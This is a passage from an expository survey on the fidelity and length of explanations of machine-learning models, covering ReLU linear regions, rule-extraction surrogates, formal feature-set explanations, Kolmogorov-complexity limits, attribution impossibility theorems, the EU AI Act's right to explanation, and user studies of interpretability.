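Many neural networks also have an exact restatement. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs, then outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with three such units that computes a score for "refer" from income alone, where *x* is income in tens of thousands of dollars:

*s*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 2) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 4) + ReLU(*x* − 6)

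Each unit switches on at a different income, and between those points the network is a straight line:

| Income | Units switched on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | None | 0 |
| $20,000 to $40,000 | First | *x* − 2 |
| $40,000 to $60,000 | First and second | 6 − *x* |
| Above $60,000 | All three | 0 |

This table explains the network completely and exactly. Applicants with incomes of $30,000 and $50,000 both score 1, but another $10,000 would raise the first score to 2 and lower the second to 0.

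The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which units are on, every layer is linear, so the score of each class is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A region is a set of inputs that switch on the same units, and each region has a formula for each class.

With one input and one layer of *n* units, there are at most *n* + 1 regions. With two inputs, each unit switches on along a line, and *n* lines divide a plane into at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions, which is 7 for three units. For *d* inputs the limit is

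C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units from *n*. A layer of 100 units can have 166,751 regions with three features and about 19 trillion with ten.

Adding layers can increase the number of straight pieces much faster than adding units to a single layer. On inputs from 0 to 1, the two-unit network 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. If we feed its output into a second copy, the result has two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces, whereas a single layer of 40 units can produce at most 41.

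Getting the exact formula for one applicant requires running the network once, noting which units are on, and multiplying out the weights. This takes very little computation and meets the case-by-case reading for every instance and class. But each region may be tiny, so the formula may not apply to an applicant who earns slightly more. The whole-model reading requires the full list of regions, which is far too long to read for any network of realistic size.

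### Surrogates fitted to the whole model

When an exact restatement is too long, one can limit the size of the explanation and accept some errors. TREPAN's trees from the 1990s had at most 15 internal nodes, and *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a 31-node tree that imitates a random forest for diabetes risk. The researchers asked people questions about patients and checked whether the tree's answers were true of the forest. The check matters because people can read a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

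*Function Trees* (2024) reports a surrogate that closely matched a random forest trained on simulated data, with a typical error of 0.053. The surrogate showed that the forest had learned several three-way interactions absent from the process that generated the data.

Random testing can put a limit on a surrogate's error. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs, it passes *m* random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. Suppose it comes from a set of *H* candidates. Then

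*m* ≥ (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

tests are enough to reject every candidate that bad, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 1,700 tests. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for decision trees (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It limits only the average error on the distribution of test inputs.

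A more ambitious attempt, FidexGlo, extracts rules from image classifiers as well as tabular models (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, *Fidex and FidexGlo*, 2025). The model's first layer has to round each input to one of a fixed number of values, so that the model's decision boundaries lie at known thresholds. Tree ensembles already have such boundaries. For each training instance, the algorithm builds a rule by repeatedly adding the threshold that most improves agreement with the model. It then ranks the rules by how many training instances they cover, and keeps them in that order until they cover every training instance.

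These are some of the averages on test data:

| Data | Model | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | Ensemble of small networks | 99.4% | 14 | 2.2 |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | Random forest | 98.5% | 29 | 2.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Small image network | 96.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | Large image network | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
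| Cracks in buildings | Large image network | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The tabular results are impressive, since anyone can read 14 short rules. The image results are less impressive. The network for digits is wrong on only 0.6% of test images, but the rules disagree with it on 3.6%, so they are a poor guide to its mistakes. About three-quarters of the faces are unhappy, so a rule that always said "unhappy" would probably agree with the network for faces about three-quarters of the time. Three example rules for happy faces each covered only about 30 of more than 28,000 training images. Bologna and colleagues give a time for only one case, in which extracting the rules took around 13 hours on 128 processors.

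These fidelity figures are also incomplete. If an instance matches rules for several classes, FidexGlo discards those that disagree with the model, which requires knowing the model's answer. Some test instances match no rule. In one experiment on the radar data, the researchers withheld 99% of the features and thresholds at each step, and the rules covered only 41% of test instances. Fidelity stayed about the same, so the measure apparently does not count a missing explanation as a failure.

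Rules can also come directly from an ensemble's trees. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) collect the path to every leaf and use a logic solver to select a small set that meets the user's requirements. Each selected rule is a path in one tree, which has only one vote in the ensemble, so the rule may not match the ensemble's answer. They present the method as a way to imitate the ensemble rather than as a formally correct explanation.

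### Feature sets that guarantee a prediction

Abductive explanations, which Cavalcante and Rocha used as the raw material for their rules, keep the guarantee and shorten the explanation by saying less. For a set of features *S*, the guarantee is

*f*(*x_S*; *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*

Here *x_S* holds the instance's values for the features in *S*, and *z* holds values for the rest. The set must also be minimal, with no redundant features.

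Suppose the second lender's ensemble approves an applicant with low debt, a low income and five years in the job. Low debt and a long time in the job guarantee approval, because at most one tree can then vote to decline. But the equivalent tree tests debt first, then income, then years, so its path for this applicant includes a redundant condition on income. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), this redundancy can be arbitrarily large, so a path in even a readable tree is not always the shortest reason for the decision.

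A global version requires one set *S* that works for every instance. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that there is only one minimal set of this kind, and that it contains every feature that can change a prediction. For the second lender, the set contains all three features, since each one decides the outcome for somebody. The global set is exact for all inputs, but it shows only which features one can ignore, and a neural network may have no such features.

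Bassan and colleagues then compare how hard it is to find the smallest set, for models with yes-or-no features and two classes:

| Model | For one instance | For all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means that a reasonably fast method exists. All known methods for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

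For trees and networks, the global problem is easier because the minimal set is unique. Trying to drop each feature in turn, in any order, always leads to the same set. A single instance, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sets, and the smallest may be hard to find. For a linear model, the local problem is easy because each feature makes a fixed contribution to the instance's score. One keeps the features with the largest contributions until the rest can no longer reverse the decision. The global problem has no particular instance to start from, so one must check whether any combination of values for the other features could bring the score close enough to the threshold for a given feature to matter.

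These results concern how hard explanations are to compute, not how informative they are. A decision tree's global set is easy to find partly because it answers a much simpler question than the local sets do.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Guaranteeing the same prediction for every possible input that matches an explanation often requires including nearly all the features, so later work requires only a high probability. The relevance of a feature set *K* for one instance is the probability that another instance with the same values for *K* gets the same prediction. Global relevance is the average of this probability over instances. It equals Dasgupta and colleagues' global consistency when a method explains each instance by its values for *K*.

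Averaging changes the mathematics. Suppose each of the second lender's three warning signs (high debt, low income and a short time in the job) occurs independently in half of applicants. The last column is for the approved applicant above, whose only warning sign is a low income:

| Features in *K* | Global relevance | Relevance for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.625 | 0.25 |
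| Income and debt | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

For this applicant, adding income to the explanation makes it worse, because most people with low incomes are declined. Global relevance, however, never falls when we add a feature, since splitting a group into smaller groups cannot make predictions within the groups less uniform on average. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove this in general in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. We can therefore start with all the features and remove one at a time until any further removal would take the relevance below the target. The resulting explanation is always minimal, whereas the same procedure does not guarantee this when explaining a single instance.

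When the distribution is a fixed dataset, a minimal global set of features can provably be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Finding a minimal local set, which explains a single input, is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. If the features are also independent, adding features greedily gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For a local set, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

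A fixed dataset can make the global problem too easy. If every record has its own application number, that number alone has a relevance of 1, because each record matches only itself. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, make the related objection that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space and can miss interactions between features, so they consider all possible inputs. Their algorithm looks for the set of at most *k* features with the highest global relevance, where the user chooses *k*. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it must be able to query the model on any input. The proof assumes that there are two classes, that each feature has a limited number of values, and that the features are independent, with every value having some chance of occurring.

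Their method rests on a formula that one can check by hand. Write +1 for "decline" and −1 for "approve", and let *a*, *b* and *c* be +1 if the applicant has the warning sign for debt, income or years in the job, and −1 otherwise. The majority vote is then

*f* = ½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*

The squares of the four coefficients are ¼ each and add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that

relevance(*K*) = ½ × (1 + the sum of squared coefficients of terms that use only features in *K*)

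This gives ½ × (1 + ¼) = 0.625 for income alone and ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75 for income and debt together, as in the table. One list of coefficients is enough to score every set of features.

A large model has too many terms to list, but the squares of their coefficients add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The algorithm searches for the large terms in groups and drops any group whose squares add up to too little. It then discards features that hardly appear in the remaining terms and tries every set of up to *k* of the features left. With high probability, the result is within ε of the best possible relevance. The running time grows exponentially with *k* but polynomially with the total number of features.

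The global problem is easier to approximate because rare failures have little effect on an average. Suppose a model has 50 yes-or-no features, all equally likely to be yes or no, and declines exactly one combination and approves all others. An empty explanation has a global relevance of almost 1. For the one applicant who is declined, even an explanation with 49 of the 50 features has a relevance of only ½. A global method can fail on this applicant and still be nearly optimal, but a local method has to explain this decision too.

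Koriche and Bounia tested their algorithm on small neural networks for nine tabular datasets, with every feature reduced to yes or no. The algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method, and was never more than 0.004 short of the best relevance. These results are much stronger than the guarantee at the ε = 0.35 used in the tests. Relevance for two classes can never fall below 0.5, and for three of the five datasets in the paper's main results, an empty explanation would have met the guarantee at *k* = 5. At that size, the algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on those five datasets, and the greedy method took less than a second.

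Even the best set of features can leave predictions uncertain. On a credit dataset with 20 features, the best five had a relevance of 0.783, so two applicants who matched on all five still got different predictions about 22% of the time. The set also does not show which values go with which outcome, so a reader would need a table of the 32 possible combinations to predict anything.

Assuming that features are independent causes a further problem. For the COMPAS data, the best three tests were whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and is under 25. Treating the first and third tests as independent allows for people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the relevance score includes the network's predictions for these impossible cases. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that real features depend on each other, and leave extending their work to such distributions for the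 future.

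## Is complete fidelity possible in a short explanation?

A tree that matches an ensemble exactly can be enormous, and so can the list of a network's linear regions. But these lengths depend partly on the format, and another format might describe the same model more briefly. Kolmogorov complexity removes this dependence by allowing any format. A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that returns the model's output for every input.

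A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. Two million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every object. A program that prints an object proves that the object's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

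An explanation has to be short to be readable, but being short is not enough. For example, a script that trains a network on 1,000 loan records describes the finished network exactly if it fixes the random seed. The script and the records may take up less space than the network's weights, but they would not show why the network declined a particular applicant.

### Counting the possible explanations

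Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A model with a yes-or-no output can answer each combination either way, so there are 2^1,048,576 different models. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits. Rao (2025) points out in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are at most 2^(*k*+1) − 1 programs of up to *k* bits, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than 2^24,001 of the models therefore have an exact description that fits on a page. A model picked at random would almost certainly need about a million bits, or 44 pages. Each extra input doubles the length, so a model with 30 inputs would need about 45,000 pages.

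Accepting some errors does not help much. Rao's proof shows that for a random function, any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. In the example with 20 inputs, that limit is nearly eight pages, so for almost all of those models even a seven-page explanation would be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Rao states that the same is true of any explanation noticeably shorter than the table, but this is too strong. An explanation that stores 60% of the table and gives a single answer for all the rest, whichever is more common, is wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the total.

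The counting argument proves that most possible functions have no short exact explanation, but it can't show that any particular trained model is one of them. Trained models are not random picks from all possible functions. "Answer yes if at least 11 inputs are yes" is a function of 20 inputs that fits on one line. A small network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes up 16,000 bits, plus a short program to run it. Training also favours patterns that hold across many examples, because a model that had only memorised arbitrary answers would do badly on new cases.

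### How much error must a shorter explanation have?

Rao treats an explanation as a function *g* that stands in for the model *f*, which is the whole-model reading of global fidelity. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

- ε(*k*) is the lowest error that any explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ.

The functions ε and κ describe the same curve, since ε(*k*) ≤ δ exactly when *k* ≥ κ(δ). The error can be the average over some distribution of inputs or the worst case over all inputs.

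Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns the zero-error end of the curve. If *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *f* could not be more complex than *g*.

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would equal the original model. A more precise version is that an exact explanation can't be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour, but it can be far shorter than the stored model. A network with a billion weights might, in principle, compute a function that can be described exactly on one page.

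The theorem rules out zero error but allows very small errors. Suppose a lender's model has 50 yes-or-no features and follows a one-line rule, except for 1,000 arbitrary combinations that get the opposite decision. Listing the exceptions takes about 41,000 bits, or nearly two pages. An explanation that leaves them out is wrong on fewer than one in a trillion combinations. Its worst-case error is still as large as possible, because it predicts the wrong decision for some applicants.

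Rao also derives a minimum for the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output. For a model that returns a class, this means only that some input gets the wrong class. For a model that returns a probability, the minimum is practically zero, because 0.5500001 is a different output from 0.55. The minimum also does not rise as the explanation gets shorter, so it cannot show that very short explanations have large errors.

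An explanation shorter than any exact description of a model can still have zero average error if the average leaves out some inputs. Suppose a lender's model behaves in a complicated way for applicants under 18, but nobody under 18 ever applies. An explanation can be shortened by ignoring that behavior, and its average error over actual applicants can still be zero. Rao has a lemma to the contrary, but its proof fails when the distribution leaves out some inputs. Whether such an explanation is acceptable depends on which inputs the standard has to cover.

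### Do smooth models have shorter explanations?

The outputs of many models change gradually as their inputs change. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. Rao scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, cuts the space of inputs into small cubes, and describes the model by its output at the centre of each cube. With *d* features, an error of at most δ requires *L*√*d*/(2δ) cubes along each side. For *L* = 1 and δ = 0.1, rounding up, the numbers are:

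| Features | Cubes per side | Cubes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

With *d* fixed, the explanation's length grows in proportion to (*L*/δ)^*d* × log(*L*/δ). Rao concludes that explanations of Lipschitz models grow exponentially with the number of features, but the formula gives only a sufficient length, and a shorter explanation may exist. For example, the average of ten features is a Lipschitz function that can be described in one line.

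Rao presents a second theorem as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable. According to this theorem, the worst-case error of a *k*-bit explanation is at least proportional to *L* × 2^(−*k*/*d*). But solving for *k* gives a length proportional to *d* × log(*L*/δ), which grows only linearly with the number of features. For the ten features in the table, that is about 33 bits, ignoring constants. The theorem also cannot hold for every Lipschitz function, because a constant function is Lipschitz and has a short exact description.

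A counting argument shows that Rao is nevertheless right about the hardest smooth models. Dividing each of ten features into four equal parts makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cubes. Each cube has a bump of height 0.125 at its centre, pointing either up or down. The bumps satisfy the Lipschitz condition with *L* = 1. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cube, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these explanations take about a million bits, as in the example with 20 yes-or-no inputs.

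Real inputs usually have more structure. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the length formula is 10 instead of 1,000. This limits the average error on inputs near the surface, but the explanation can be completely wrong elsewhere.

Rao also argues that local explanations are much shorter than global ones. For inputs within a distance *r* of one instance, Rao gives the explanation's length as proportional to log(*Lr*/δ), whatever the number of features. The proof works if *r* is at most δ/*L*, because the model's output then changes so little that a single number describes it. But an explanation such as "the probability of 'decline' is about 0.55 for everyone similar to you" gives no reasons. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof assumes that a short program can supply the model's output in each of many small regions without storing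 those outputs. In general, a short program can't do this, because storing those outputs is what made the global explanation long.

Covering every input takes at least on the order of (*L*/δ)^*d* neighbourhoods small enough for the proof, when the number of features *d* is fixed. Each case-by-case explanation can therefore be short, but the number of explanations needed to cover every input grows exponentially with *d*.

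### Good performance also has a minimum length

Rao's results take the model's complexity as given. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask instead whether a model that performs well has to be complex. They argue that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, in the sense that the correct outputs have no short description even when the inputs are known.
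- The AI performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation. The proof uses only one requirement for this, that the explanation be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision.

Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the AI gives to output *y* for input *x*. Its negative logarithm, the log perplexity, is small when the AI considers the correct output likely. The conditional complexity *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. If a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on *x* takes ℓ bits, then

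−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The constant *c*, which can be negative, does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for the averages of these quantities over inputs and outputs.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program:

1. Use the explanation to compute the probability of each possible output.
2. Give every output a binary code, with shorter codes for more probable outputs. The code for *y* then takes about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits.
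3. Combine the explanation, the code for *y* and a fixed decoder into a program that produces *y* from *x*.

This program cannot be shorter than *C*(*y*|*x*), which is the length of the shortest such program. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a conditional complexity of 5,000 bits, and the AI gives it a probability of 2^(−1,000). Ignoring the constant and the logarithmic term, the explanation must supply the other 4,000 bits, or about a sixth of a page.

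Suzuki and Wang leave approximately faithful explanations to future work, but their proof already covers some of them. The proof does not require the explanation to describe the AI, so it applies to any text from which one can compute probabilities for the outputs. An approximate explanation gives its own probabilities, *Q*′, and the inequality holds with *Q*′ in place of *Q*. Making an explanation too short to satisfy the original inequality therefore makes it worse at predicting the correct outputs. In this respect, the result goes further than Rao's gap theorem, which covers only exact agreement.

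### How long does the explanation have to be?

The inequality is weak when outputs are short. A program can always contain the output itself, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is at most about the length of *y*. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output:

| Output | Most that the inequality can require, up to constants |
|---|---|
| One of the lender's three classes | 1.6 bits |
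| One of 1,000 image classes | 10 bits |
| A one-page answer | 24,000 bits |
| A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 25 million bits |

Almost any explanation of a classifier is long enough to satisfy the inequality. If a chatbot answers a prompt with a page of text, the inequality allows a one-page explanation of its behaviour on that prompt. Only the last row of the table seems to require an explanation that is clearly too long for a person to read.

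Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations by noting that one can derive the explanation for any input from a global one. A global explanation must therefore be at least as long as the inequality requires for any single input. This lower bound is only the largest of the local requirements, not their sum.

Coding many outputs together gives a stronger result. The labels for the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet contain at most 500,000 bits, so the inequality could require a global explanation of up to 21 pages. The requirement might be much lower, because there may be a fairly short program for recognising objects. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the conditional complexity of a realistic environment. They infer that it is large for text because text generation worked poorly before large language models. This is reasonable evidence, but a shorter program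 may exist that researchers had not found.

Another complication is that some tasks are random, such as producing 1,000 fair coin flips. A typical result has a conditional complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a perfect AI gives every sequence a probability of 2^(−1,000), so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The inequality then places no requirement on the explanation, and "each flip is fair" is a complete one. The requirement becomes substantial only if the correct outputs contain a lot of detail that is neither random nor the result of a short rule. Suzuki and Wang give the extreme case of an environment with one correct output, a long string without any pattern. A perfect AI must then contain that string, and so must any completely faithful explanation of the AI.

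They also point out that a model's code and weights already form a completely faithful explanation. Seven billion weights of 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits. A person reading nonstop at an ordinary 238 words per minute could read about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years. Nobody could use such an explanation, but the theorem does not show that the shortest complete explanation is anywhere near as long.

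### Limits for attributions and local surrogates

Other results apply to particular kinds of explanation, whatever their length. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attributions with two properties. First, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of reference inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

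If a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.60 for an applicant and 0.40 on average, income must get a score of +0.20. This is true whether a slightly higher income would raise the output or lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both, because changing the model far from the applicant can change the score. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of predicting which way the output will move any better than by random guessing.

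The theorem assumes the model could be any function in a rich class, which includes the functions that neural networks can compute. It is also a worst-case result, so real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients still did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients and LIME could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing. For small enough changes to the input, a plain gradient provably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs.

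Local surrogates have a related limit. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood. They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the simple type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*.

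The ReLU network's score for "refer" rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from $20,000 to $40,000, then falls back to 0 at $60,000. The best straight line over this range is the constant 1, which is off by up to 1, so *d* = 1. A local surrogate fitted at $30,000 is exact there but gives a score of 4 at $60,000, where the network gives 0. If the model is of the simple type, *d* is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation. Otherwise, the theorem rules out using one simple surrogate for every input but allows a different one for each neighbourhood.

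*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others. The proof, checked by the computer program Lean, relies on different models fitting the data about equally well. These models can rank two collinear features in opposite orders, so one fixed ranking cannot be right for all of them. This is a problem for claims about a whole family of models, but a lender explaining one fixed model can still rank its features correctly.

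An explanation can also be faithful but uninformative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider the set of functions that a model could be, given its prediction for one instance. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. If we know only that a model is differentiable, its exact gradient at one applicant is uninformative, because the model could still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

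Gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP scores become informative if the tree is shallow. The developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for every instance. If they are right, the case-by-case reading of global fidelity would also require a fairly simple model, unless the explanations came with such guarantees.

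### What does the law require?

Rao concludes that regulation cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the minimum error grows as models become more complex, but Rao's bound does not. The definitions do imply the narrower claim that no explanation can meet a rule requiring an error of at most δ in at most *k* bits if *k* < κ(δ). Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But this does not require zero error. Suzuki and Wang conclude more broadly that AI governance should assume explanations will never be completely faithful.

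Article 86 of the Act requires much less than complete fidelity. It applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations. The 2024 text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, allows exceptions under EU or national law and applies the right only where EU law does not already provide it.

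The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a start date of 2 August 2026, but it predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* is based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes those amendments, so the original wording and start date may no longer apply.

Neither impossibility result conflicts with this right. A declined applicant is entitled to an explanation of one decision, not a description of the lender's model on every possible input. Suzuki and Wang's inequality requires less than two bits, up to constants, even for a completely faithful account of the model's behaviour on that application. The right also covers the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer reviewed its output, which no measure of fidelity to the model would capture.

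A more relevant objection comes from Günther and colleagues, who doubt that current local methods satisfy Article 86, because without further guarantees one cannot learn anything definite about the model from the explanations these methods produce. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively. An attribution of +0.30 for debt gives an applicant little to challenge. "The model declines everyone who owes more than $20,000 and earns less than $35,000" is also short, but the applicant could dispute the figures and an auditor could test the rule on other cases.

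## How complete an explanation can people use?

A complete explanation may be of no use to the person who receives it. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off between completeness and interpretability. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate what the model will do in more situations, and more interpretable if it is easier to understand. A full list of a network's weights and operations would be complete, but nobody could read it. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge explanation methods along the whole range from most interpretable to most complete, instead of at one point.

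People may be unable to use a more complete explanation because it is too long, relies on concepts they don't know, or comes as many local explanations that they have to combine themselves.

### Length and unfamiliar concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what length and new concepts cost the reader. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. Nobody knows what aliens like, so participants had to rely on the rules. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Of the 900 people they recruited online, Lage and colleagues analysed 367, nearly all of the others having failed a practice test. The table shows how each change to the rules affected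 the time people took to answer correctly, in seconds:

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero, and the effects of extra lines and terms were significant in only one of the two settings. A new concept took about as long to process as five or six extra lines. People were faster when the rules spelled a concept out each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name, as in a computer program, even though using the name makes the explanation shorter.

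That comparison probably overstates how much new concepts slow people down. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people had to use every new concept but could skim past irrelevant lines. Each question was also about a different alien, which discouraged people from carrying anything over between questions. One more rule that mentions debt-to-income ratios would hardly slow down a loan officer who works with them every day.

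Longer rules did not make people significantly less accurate, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that in an earlier round with 600 recruits, accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer. The longest explanations in the 2019 experiment on length had ten lines, whereas FidexGlo produces 6,082 rules for a handwritten-digit classifier. At one second per line, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes to find the answer for a single image. This extrapolation is crude. A computer could find the relevant rule at once, but the person would then be reading a local explanation.

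The type of question had a clearer effect on accuracy than length did. In the experiment on length, asking about a changed fact instead of a simple prediction cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about four for medicines and more than five for meals. Applicants ask this kind of question when they want to know what would have happened if they had owed $5,000 less. People can get such questions wrong even when the explanation contains the answer.

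### Showing people the whole model

Some models are small enough to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model that predicts New York apartment prices as a weighted sum of features, so its weights are a complete and exact explanation. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. In the first three, the model had either two features or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and the two versions' predictions matched for nearly all of them.

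People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The comparison for the eight-weight group was not originally planned, but the second experiment reproduced the result of the first.

The researchers also tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The weights showed why. Yet in every experiment except the third, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not. In the third, people estimated each price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference between the groups disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms.

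Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload. The effect of the message fits this explanation, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much to take in. A clear formula may also discourage people from checking the case in front of them.

These results do not show that less complete explanations are better in general. According to Lage and colleagues, a qualitative study by Kulesza and others (2013) varied the completeness of explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for understanding the system accurately. Someone who has time to study a model and wants to know how it works may need a full explanation, even if someone judging one apartment may do better without it.

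### Combining local explanations

The pilot study in *LIMEtree* compared explaining several classes together with explaining each one separately. Eight people, six of them with a background in machine learning, saw an image divided into three segments with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. In one part of the study they had six LIME explanations, one per class, and in the other they had one tree for all six classes. They then had to say how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another.

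Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, but they were poor judges of how well they were doing. They all rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy.

With only eight people, the difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance. If it isn't, people may have done better because they had less to combine or because the tree was more faithful. With only three segments, the tree can match the model exactly, while LIME's weighted sums generally can't. Still, the study tested what people could do with the explanations, whereas the votes in the NormLIME study measured only plausibility.

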